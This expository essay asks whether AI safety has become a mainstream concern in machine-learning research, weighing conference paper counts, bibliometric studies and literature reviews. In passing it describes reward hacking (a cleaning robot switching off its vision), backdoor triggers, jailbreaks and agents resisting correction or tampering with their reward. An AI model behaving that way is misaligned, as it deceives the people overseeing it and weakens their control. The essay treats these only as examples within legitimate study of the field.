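# Has Safety Become a Mainstream Concern in AI Research?

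## What it means for safety to be mainstream

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from failing or causing harm. It began in a small community that grew up mostly outside universities, as Silva and Oduro (2026) recount in *Whose Safety?*, a study of papers from ten AI conferences. Since then safety papers have entered the main programmes of the large machine-learning conferences, the companies that build the most capable models have published safety frameworks, and governments have set up safety institutes. People who study the field disagree about whether these changes have made safety a mainstream concern of AI research or whether it is still the work of specialists, though there are now more of them.

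The obvious measure of whether safety is mainstream is the safety share, the fraction of papers at a set of conferences in a given year that are about safety. This share has risen steeply since 2023, but it cannot settle the question alone. It depends on how safety is defined, and very different fields can have the same share. For example, the share is 5% if one research group in twenty works only on safety, and also if every group devotes a twentieth of its papers to safety.

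### What the words cover

Broad safety is any research meant to stop AI systems from failing or causing harm, including work on robustness, reliability, security and explainability. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a similar definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines safety research as research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. A new training method that only raises accuracy does not meet this definition.

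Calibration is a good example of broad safety research. As Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, when a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those occasions. Calibration helps human operators judge when to trust the model and when to override it, which is useful regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

Frontier safety is much narrower. It covers the misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable general-purpose systems. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Testing whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon is an example of frontier safety work. Silva and Oduro count only frontier work as safety, and put robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate class.

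AI ethics studies harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. In a well-known 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in health care referred too few Black patients. Ethics and broad safety overlap. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts research on unwanted bias as safety but leaves out most work on privacy, while Silva and Oduro usually classify both as ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue that the fields are divided because safety researchers often blame problems on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame them on the social and technical arrangements in which people build and use the system.

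Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an attacker. A self-driving car, for example, can kill someone if it misreads a stop sign in a rare situation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the car has to recognise a sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

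Security research studies deliberate tampering and attacks, so it overlaps with robustness research on hostile inputs. Its problems include backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. In an example from the same paper, a face-recognition system controls a building's door and works normally until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then it lets that person in. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the fault, since the model behaves correctly on almost everything else.

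CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes the term "AI safety" as a "fuzzy catch-all", and the amount of research counted as safety work depends heavily on the definition used.

### Four senses of "mainstream"

Safety can be mainstream because many papers are about it (safety share), because those papers come from many parts of AI (spread), or because people who don't specialize in safety write them. It can also be mainstream as a routine duty that every researcher attends to, whatever their paper is about.

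Safety's share of papers, its spread across subfields, its range of authors and the use of safety tests in other research can vary independently. Suppose AI research has ten subfields, each publishing 1,000 papers a year, and 800 of the 10,000 papers are about safety, a share of 8%. If all 800 concern language models, safety accounts for 80% of the papers in that subfield and none in the other nine. If each subfield has 80 safety papers, the spread is even, but the same few hundred specialists may have written all of them, applying the same methods to vision, robotics and speech while the people who normally work in those subfields carry on as before. If those people write the 800 papers instead, authorship is broader too, but the other 9,200 papers may still contain no safety tests.

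The reverse can also happen. If all 10,000 papers reported how their systems break under strange inputs, but none made safety its main subject, the safety share would be zero even though every paper showed concern for safety. Drug trials are a little like this, in that investigators routinely report side effects but few would call themselves safety researchers.

Counts of papers exclude this kind of routine attention by design. The Emerging Technology Observatory does not count an article about something else as a safety article just because it includes a short impact assessment. Silva and Oduro likewise drop any paper in which safety is a side note. Both rules make sense for measuring a research topic, but evidence of routine attention has to come from elsewhere, such as conference rules or the contents of papers on other subjects.

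Authorship is also hard to use as a measure because researchers change specialties. A vision researcher who writes one paper on adversarial attacks is a non-specialist doing safety work. If she then writes only safety papers for five years, she becomes a specialist, and a study that classifies authors by their whole record will count her as one. Recruitment of this sort is a real effect on the field, but it could look like isolation in such a study.

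### Why separate reasons matter

Safety papers might increase in robotics because robots have begun to work beside people, in medical imaging because models trained in one hospital fail in another, and in finance because regulators ask how a model reached its decision. If three groups with different problems came to the same concern in this way, that would suggest a cause general to AI or its use. But papers might instead increase in all three fields because each group has adopted the same chatbots and is writing about how to trick them. The growth would then have a single cause, and it might recede if the product changed or the topic went out of fashion.

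When *n* measurements all correlate with one another to degree *r*, their average carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent measurements. Ten subfields whose growth correlates at 0.9 therefore provide about as much information as 1.1 independent subfields, compared with 5.3 if the correlation is 0.1. *r* is hard to estimate precisely for AI subfields, but the formula shows that a long list of growing subfields is weak evidence if they all grew for the same reason.

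*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) is decent evidence that the older strands had separate roots. It compares AI safety with fair machine learning and human-in-the-loop autonomy (the design of robots and other automated systems that operate around people), and finds that the three "lack a common origin". In its account, AI safety formed around the fear that AI could escape human control. Fair machine learning grew from data-mining researchers' concern about bias and gained support from journalism on the use of algorithms in pretrial detention. Work on autonomy took its approach from control theory and aerospace, where engineers had long had to prove that a system would stay within safe limits.

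Two reviews of the literature fit this picture. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched publication databases for papers up to 2019 and attributed the fastest growth mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the terms that occurred together formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error under constraints), supervised learning with noisy data, and adversarial attack and defence. They liken these to older traditions of safety work in aviation and medicine, control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity. However, their search terms included every word beginning with "robust", so the results inevitably included a good deal of ordinary work on noisy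 data. They also ran the search in November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it shows that safety research had several sources before the chatbot boom but very little about what drove the growth that followed.

The change would still be real if it had a shared cause. If most subfields come to work with language models, concern about these models may last in all of them. But it would be a different kind of change, and it would depend more heavily on a single technology.

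### The safety agendas, 2015 to 2023

In January 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, drafted an open letter that called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The letter did not list specific experiments. Thousands of people signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

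*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes five research problems related to accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). It might throw away something valuable because asking a person every time would take too long. This is the problem of scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people don't have time to check everything it does. The robot might also put a wet mop in an electrical socket while learning how to use it (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they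 are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose a cleaning robot as their example. Public debate at the time focused on superintelligent machines, and they thought such scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. A machine-learning researcher with no interest in the far future could run experiments on any of the five problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems to cases from real deployments and looked for aspects that the original framework had missed.

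In 2021, Dean and colleagues still described AI safety as a nascent community with no independent conference, although workshops and panels on it were regularly held at the big machine-learning meetings. The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues published a wider agenda covering robustness, alignment, monitoring and systemic safety. The first two were familiar from earlier work. Monitoring meant detecting misuse, odd inputs and hidden functions in a model, and systemic safety meant using machine learning against broader dangers to AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued for starting early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also gave the example of the internet, whose designers left security for later and whose users have relied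 on patches since.

In May 2023, Russell told CNN that researchers had "really no idea" what was going on inside large language models. That year, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that he considered digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. A call for a moratorium on AI research also won broad support in 2023. Roytburg and Miller take this support as a sign that the safety and ethics communities both distrust unchecked development. Silva and Oduro follow earlier scholars in dating the institutional rise of safety to the same year.

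Meanwhile, the meaning of "safety" was broadening in some uses and narrowing in others. Semafor reported that "AI safety" had expanded beyond existential risk to include issues such as bias, which annoyed some safety researchers and pleased others. Yet the frameworks that leading AI companies later published mostly focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Silva and Oduro think this narrower meaning is the one that now carries institutional weight. Two people who say safety has become mainstream may therefore mean different things.

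### Conference papers as a sample of the field

Most of the evidence on this question comes from conferences, which play much of the role in AI that journals play in other sciences. The best-known general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline, the organisers reject papers that break the rules, other researchers review the rest, and senior reviewers called area chairs help decide which to accept. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers rejected 779 without review and authors withdrew another 5,042, leaving about 13,700 for a decision. ICLR accepted 5,355, or 27.4% of the valid submissions and about 39% of those that remained.

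The accepted papers form the main track. Conferences also run other programmes. The ICML website for 2026, for example, lists workshops, position papers and a journal track separately. The distinction matters because workshops often serve people who already share an interest, while a safety paper in the main track has competed with papers on every other topic and been judged by reviewers who may not care about safety.

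This is why the large conferences are a reasonable sample. Their proceedings are public and dated, and the general conferences accept work from many subfields under one set of rules. Roytburg and Miller chose conference papers over preprints (drafts posted online before review) because preprints have not passed peer review and many of them later appear at a conference, so including both would risk counting the same work twice.

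The sample still has gaps. Of the 69,290 papers that Silva and Oduro analysed, 76.5% came from four machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from three on natural language processing, and the rest from ethics venues. None of the ten venues specialises in computer vision or robotics, so research in those subfields appears only when its authors send it to a general conference. Much safety work also never goes through peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that parts of the safety community hold their discussions on online forums, and Juric and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, decided to keep most of its work unpublished. Conference counts are therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered general AI research than of how much safety research exists.

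### Four views

On the broadest reading of this record, safety has become an ordinary topic that researchers across AI take up like any other. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* presents the more modest view that safety research is growing fast but remains a small speciality within AI. Sceptics suspect that much of the growth comes from researchers applying the safety label to work they would have done anyway. Silva and Oduro accept that safety has spread but argue that only a narrow version has done so, one concerned with how models behave and seldom with the people whom AI systems harm.

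## The view that safety is now ordinary AI research

Some people who regard safety as ordinary AI research think it became ordinary only recently, around the time chatbots came into wide use. Others think it always was, because engineers were making classifiers more reliable and robots less dangerous long before "AI safety" became a common phrase. A recent change should be visible in the papers that the main conferences accept each year, whereas evidence of a long history has to come from older work, which often went by other names.

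### The rise in conference papers

The most detailed yearly count is the AI Safety Research Tracker, a 2026 project with a grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The team had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sort every paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is close to frontier safety, though it also includes work on adversarial attacks. Papers on calibration, or on why chatbots invent facts, would normally go in a different class. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The team has published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check any decision.

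| Year | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

At a poster session with 600 papers, these shares would mean about two safety papers in 2019 and about 50 in 2026.

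Roughly nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted 85% more papers in 2025 than in 2023. If safety had kept its 2023 share of 1.5%, there would have been about 187 safety papers in 2025. There were 744, so about three-quarters of them reflect safety's higher share.

The 2026 figure is provisional because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The three conferences have had similar safety shares in the past, so adding NeurIPS will probably change the number of papers much more than the share. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, by Silva and Oduro's count. If it accepts about as many in 2026, fewer than about 1% of them would have to be about safety for the year's overall share to fall back to 6.1%.

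The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Authors submit conference papers several months before the meeting, so most of the 2024 papers probably date from 2023 and early 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could use and which gave ordinary researchers something to test. But the public warnings about AI and the first government safety institutes also came in 2023, and a yearly count can't show how much each contributed.

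Other counts also show a rise. Silva and Oduro, who also used a language model but covered ten venues, found an increase from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts for keywords at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing. They defined safety much more broadly, to include hate speech, fairness and factual accuracy. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. By this definition, safety was already a fairly common topic in papers written before ChatGPT came out. Its share has grown by only about a third since then, while frontier safety has grown much faster, from almost nothing.

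People at the conferences had noticed a change before these counts existed. In 2024 an alignment researcher who attended them wrote that parts of alignment and safety research were now "completely mainstream". The researcher estimated that about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML had gone to work relevant to safety or alignment, and that safety concerns partly motivated hundreds of papers. The Tracker's count of 370 safety papers for 2024 makes the claim about hundreds of papers plausible. The awards are weaker evidence, since a conference gives very few of them and "relevant to safety" is a loose test.

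### Who is behind the papers

The number of safety papers could be growing simply because there are more specialists or because each one publishes more. To test this, the Tracker's team listed safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and searched for their names in the opening part and acknowledgements of each safety paper. A language model then checked each match to distinguish authors' affiliations from thanks for support, and to discard other mentions, such as a company named only because the paper tested its chatbot.

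In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. (The team couldn't retrieve the text of the other 45 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed.) Papers with no visible tie to the specialist groups increased from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the additional papers.

One would expect this pattern if safety had become a normal topic. A student in an ordinary language-processing group might write about jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules) because her supervisor finds them interesting, and her paper would have no tie to any safety organisation. If a few organisations had instead produced the growth by hiring staff and paying for projects, most of the new papers should carry their names.

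Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, however. If one of the five had lacked a tie, the share for 2019 would have been 44% instead of 56%. If we treat the nine as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%. The totals for all years allow a better comparison. The team found ties for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text it could retrieve. Without the 2026 papers, the count is about 450 out of 1,350, or a third. The fall from a third to 16% in 2026 doesn't depend on the 2019 figure, and even if all 45 missing papers had ties, the share for 2026 would be below 20%.

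The true number of ties is almost certainly higher than 150. The search finds only organisations on its list, and new safety groups appear every year, so the list may miss more of them in recent papers. The team also checked for affiliations only on the first page and at the beginning of the acknowledgements, so it would miss a mentor from a safety fellowship who is thanked in an appendix. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which would hardly change the result. For the 2026 share to reach a third, 318 of the 954 papers would need a tie, more than twice as many as the search found.

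More seriously, a tie to a listed organisation is a poor test of whether someone is a specialist. A professor whose whole laboratory works on alignment counts as an outsider if neither her university nor her funder is on the list. The list also includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, and most researchers at both work on other things. The team says it was deliberately lenient in crediting papers to organisations that aren't companies, and that this raised Mila's total. So the figures are a lower bound on ties to the listed groups, but they could overstate or understate the number of papers by specialists.

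Still, no listed organisation led much more than 2% of the papers. The team tried to identify which organisation had led each one. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies rank higher if one counts every paper on which they have an author, because their researchers often join or mentor projects that someone else leads. By that count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

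Philanthropic money is more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long supported AI safety, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, but Open Philanthropy's indirect influence may be greater, since a grant can pay for a course or dataset that many people later use without mentioning the funder.

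The researcher who called parts of the field mainstream in 2024 also had the impression that general machine-learning researchers were independently rediscovering ideas one to five years after the safety community had discussed them. Their papers almost never cited the earlier discussions, and in many cases the authors seemed unaware of them. In other cases, the researcher suspected that authors left out the earlier work to make their own look new. This is only one person's impression, but independent rediscovery would be better evidence of general concern than a fashion that spread from a few laboratories.

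Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, while AI ethics has had two since 2018. Safety researchers who want peer review at a conference usually have to submit to a general one. This inflates safety's presence at general conferences, so comparing the shares of safety and ethics papers at NeurIPS or ICML is unfair to ethics. It can't explain the rise since 2019, however, because safety had no conference of its own then either.

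### An older body of safety research

The case for a longer history rests largely on *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers from before the recent boom. It examines which risks researchers had studied at each stage of an AI system's life and what remedies they had proposed.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index journals and conferences across the sciences. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept about one in seven of these papers after screening the titles and abstracts and reading the full texts of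 those that remained. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or dealt with one narrow application.

They sorted these papers by the kind of risk that each one addresses.

| Type of risk | Papers | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | A model learns from examples with wrong labels |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Nobody can tell why a model reached its decision |
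| System misspecification | 66 | Designers misjudge what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | An agent's goals differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | A robot tries something dangerous while it is learning |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | An attacker tampers with the training data |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Conditions change after training |
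| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | An agent interferes with its own reward signal |

The numbers add up to 475 because some papers address several risks. The smallest group includes the few papers on extinction or on how to contain a superintelligent machine, along with mathematical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction. Papers on problems with noisy data are more than five times as common as papers in this group.

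Much of this work consists of small changes to standard methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent normally learns to earn the highest expected total reward. A common safe version, the constrained Markov decision process, attaches a cost *c* as well as a reward *r* to what happens at each step *t*, and sets a limit *d* on the expected total cost:

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

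A warehouse robot might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 whenever it comes within half a metre of a person. If the limit *d* is 0.1 per shift, the robot may come that close no more than once in ten shifts on average, even if it could deliver far more parcels by ignoring the limit. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, enough extra parcels could make up for a near miss. The safe-learning papers in the review share other concerns with control engineering, such as stability.

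Research on adversarial attacks changes the objective in a different way. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters *θ* to minimise its average loss *L*, a measure of error, on inputs *x* with correct labels *y*. Adversarial training first finds the small change *δ* to each input that does the most damage, and then adjusts the model to do as well as it can on the altered inputs:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where the size of *δ* is at most *ε*

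The number *ε* sets how much the attacker may alter an input. For an image, it might be small enough that a person would see no difference. This is a case of robust optimisation, the search for the choice that works best under the worst conditions in some range.

Some papers on monitoring present ways to make a model's decisions understandable to the people responsible for it. One influential method in the review tests whether a concept that people recognise affects what a network does. It could show, for example, whether a network that labels an image "zebra" relies on the stripes. Other monitoring papers deal with violations of privacy or of ethical principles.

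The methods are mostly practical too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify 115 of the 383 papers as work on algorithms developed and tested on data, and 86 as work on agents in simulated environments, which together make up just over half. Another 48 provide benchmarks, datasets or ways to check a system for weaknesses, and only 15 are purely philosophical. But just 7, fewer than 2%, involve real-world tests of systems such as robots that work alongside people. A safety engineer from another industry would probably find that figure low.

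### Safety as a branch of engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use these results to argue that AI safety is part of technological safety, the effort to keep machines and other products from hurting people. Each new technology has required its own safety methods, as AI does now. On this view, a researcher who makes a medical classifier less sensitive to noisy scans is doing AI safety research, regardless of her views on superintelligence.

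Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry about the effects of equating safety with existential risk. Researchers who care about safe systems but doubt predictions of catastrophe may feel that the field isn't for them. The public may conclude that safety matters only in extreme scenarios, and people who reject those scenarios may resist safety measures altogether. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh consider existential risk a significant subject for research and policy, but they object to defining the field by it.

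By Kasirzadeh's summary in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), about two-thirds of the papers in the review propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and only a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction. She writes that engineers in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity all build in redundancy, monitor systems continuously so that they can correct faults, and revise the rules as evidence accumulates. AI regulators could copy specific institutions, such as the confidential database in which aviation workers report near misses.

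Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, and that modern airworthiness rules grew out of simple inspections over decades of learning from failures. The second is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or reduces public trust in the field. Visible short-term benefits could also help justify spending on long-term risks.

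In her reply about aircraft, she assumes that people will be able to learn from failures. A crash kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage for investigators to study. People who worry about loss of control fear a failure that nobody could correct afterwards, so the history of aviation does little to reassure them. The analogy works much better for the systems that most of the 383 papers study, whose failures are local and can be repeated in a laboratory. The engineering view could therefore be right about existing research even if it is too optimistic about future systems.

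### What the review can show about the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected papers for being about safety, so their review shows how varied safety research was, but not how common it was. Their search could have returned the same 383 papers whether the databases contained 10,000 AI papers or a million. Those 383 would be 3.8% of the smaller collection and 0.04% of the larger one, and only the 3.8% share would give any support to the idea that safety was a normal part of AI research.

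The way the papers were selected also affects their variety. The search term "robust" is broad, which probably helps explain why noise and outliers form the largest group. Requiring a clear safety motive should have removed some routine work on accuracy. But the rule against narrow applications excludes papers, such as one on safe AI for electrical grids, that would be some of the best evidence that people in ordinary applied fields take safety seriously.

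A later study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggests that the findings depend heavily on how the papers are selected. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 more, collected up to July 2025 from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual authors known for safety research. In this larger collection, AI safety appears as a mainly anticipatory field, concerned with risks from what AI systems may become able to do. The later date could explain part of the difference, since the field changed a great deal after 2023. But nearly four-fifths of the papers now came from known safety groups and authors, which very likely affected the result too.

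The dates in the original review also cast doubt on the word "always". The review has 12 entries for 2015, 10 for 2017, 104 for 2022 and 117 for the first ten months of 2023, if each paper is counted once for each risk it addresses. Almost four-fifths of the entries since 2015 are from 2020 or later. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that the spread of deep learning partly explains the increase. Most of this research is recent, although the engineering traditions behind it are old. Without yearly totals for AI as a whole, it is impossible to say whether safety research grew faster than the rest of the field.

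Testing the claim of a long history requires measuring safety papers as a share of all AI papers. The Tracker's team did this for frontier safety and found a share of 1% or less in every year from 2019 to 2022, so that kind of research was not ordinary then. The 9% that Chalkidis and Søgaard found for 2022 is more favourable to the claim, but their count begins in that year. It is also dominated by papers on false information, discrimination and hate speech, and provides little information about the work on noisy data and safe robots that makes up so much of the older literature.

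## The view that safety is still a small speciality

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew by 312% over the period, but that safety made up only about 2% of all AI research. This is the broadest count of safety research, covering journals, conferences and preprints from across the sciences, not just the leading machine-learning conferences.

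The best evidence that safety is still a small speciality is ETO's finding that it makes up only 2% of AI research, particularly because ETO defines safety so broadly. Its definition includes testing AI systems in the settings where people use them, and even work on user training and on systems that can coordinate with humans. Frontier safety must therefore make up much less than 2%. The 8% share at the big conferences doesn't contradict ETO's figure, since ETO covers a far larger and more varied literature.

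### How ETO identifies safety papers

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and decided whether each one was about safety. They then wrote 83 rough rules for spotting safety papers, mostly based on particular words, venues or dates, and used them to label a larger set that included another 15,000 AI articles. Finally, they trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in their database.

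According to ETO's *Documentation* for the database, in a test, about 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety were about safety, and it found about 80% of the safety articles. The false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. If the same rates held across the database, the true number of safety articles would be about 45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798, or 41,000.

The true number could be lower still. ETO drew some of its labelled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety papers were probably more common in the test than in AI research as a whole. When safety papers are rarer, a larger share of the papers a classifier flags are false alarms. Applying the definition also requires judgement. A second researcher who labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first label on only 75% of them.

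These errors affect the exact count but are too small to change the conclusion. Safety would make up 10% of AI research only if the classifier missed at least four in five safety papers.

### Fast growth and a small share

An earlier edition of the analysis, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, found that AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. AI research as a whole grew by 121% over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share of it rose by a factor of only about 1.9 (4.15 / 2.21).

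The 2% figure pools six years, so it doesn't show this rise. If safety and AI research both grew at steady rates, safety's share would have been about 1.3% in 2017 and 2.5% in 2022. Even 2.5% is small compared with the six-year shares of established subfields such as computer vision (32% of AI articles), robotics (15%) and natural language processing (11%).

ETO has since extended its Research Almanac, the website that presents these counts, to cover 2019 to 2024. The Almanac's safety page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety's share is now about 3%. The table shows the nine countries that appear in both lists, with safety shares calculated from ETO's counts.

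| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 13.0 | 11.4 |
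| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 2.5% | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 26.9 | 13.9 |

Safety is a small part of AI research in all nine of these countries. The worldwide share is especially low because China and India, which together account for about a third of AI articles, publish relatively little on safety, at least in English. But safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all of them. In China, for example, it grew by 365%, compared with 119% for AI research as a whole.

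The apparent rise from 2% to 3% may really be only about half a percentage point, because the rounded totals in the earliest edition, 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million, come to 2.5%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions changes to the data on authors' affiliations. These changes probably explain why the number of American safety articles fell from roughly 13,500 in the 2018–2023 edition to 11,829 in the new one, even though the new period drops a year with few safety articles and adds one with more.

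Whether 56,000 articles seems small depends on the comparison. For the same years, ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models and nearly 200,000 on AI in medicine. But it counts only about 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, and few people would call self-driving technology neglected.

### What the citation figures show

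In the 2018–2023 edition, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This could mean that safety has more influence than its size suggests, but articles on a young topic can also gain citations quickly because many newcomers cite the same few works.

Suppose two topics each have 1,000 articles, and every new article cites ten earlier ones on its own topic. If one topic gains 200 articles next year, its existing articles will receive two citations each on average. If the other gains 1,000, they will receive ten each. The faster-growing topic would look five times as influential, even if nobody outside it had read its papers.

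The authors' nationality also explains part of the gap. American articles tend to receive many citations, and they make up 21% of safety research but only 14% of AI research. Comparing articles from the same country removes most of this effect. Safety articles still receive more citations on average in all nine countries, but the typical lead is about a third, compared with 75% worldwide for 2018–2023. Among large companies, the average safety article has more citations than the average AI article at Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, but fewer at Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Baidu.

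The American figures suggest that a few famous papers aren't the main reason for safety's higher citation average. Outside the top tenth of articles by citations, which ETO lists separately, American safety articles average about 18 citations, compared with between 10 and 11 for American AI articles. So ordinary safety papers seem to do well too, despite having had less time on average to collect citations.

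Safety research is therefore probably cited a little more than similar AI research. But these figures don't separate citations by other safety papers from citations by papers on other subjects, which would be necessary to measure its influence on the rest of AI.

### CSET's map of research clusters

Before ETO had a classifier for safety, CSET tried to find safety research by looking at which papers cite one another. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya's 2022 study used CSET's Map of Science, which sorts the world's research papers into clusters based on their citations. Papers in the same cluster tend to draw on the same earlier work, even if they use different terms.

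Toner and Acharya looked for three kinds of safety research: robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from human behaviour or feedback. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a relevant keyword, such as "adversarial example" or "inverse reinforcement learning". After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each, they kept 13. They then checked random samples and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

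That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. By the same measure there were nearly 2,000 AI clusters, with more than 1.9 million papers, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

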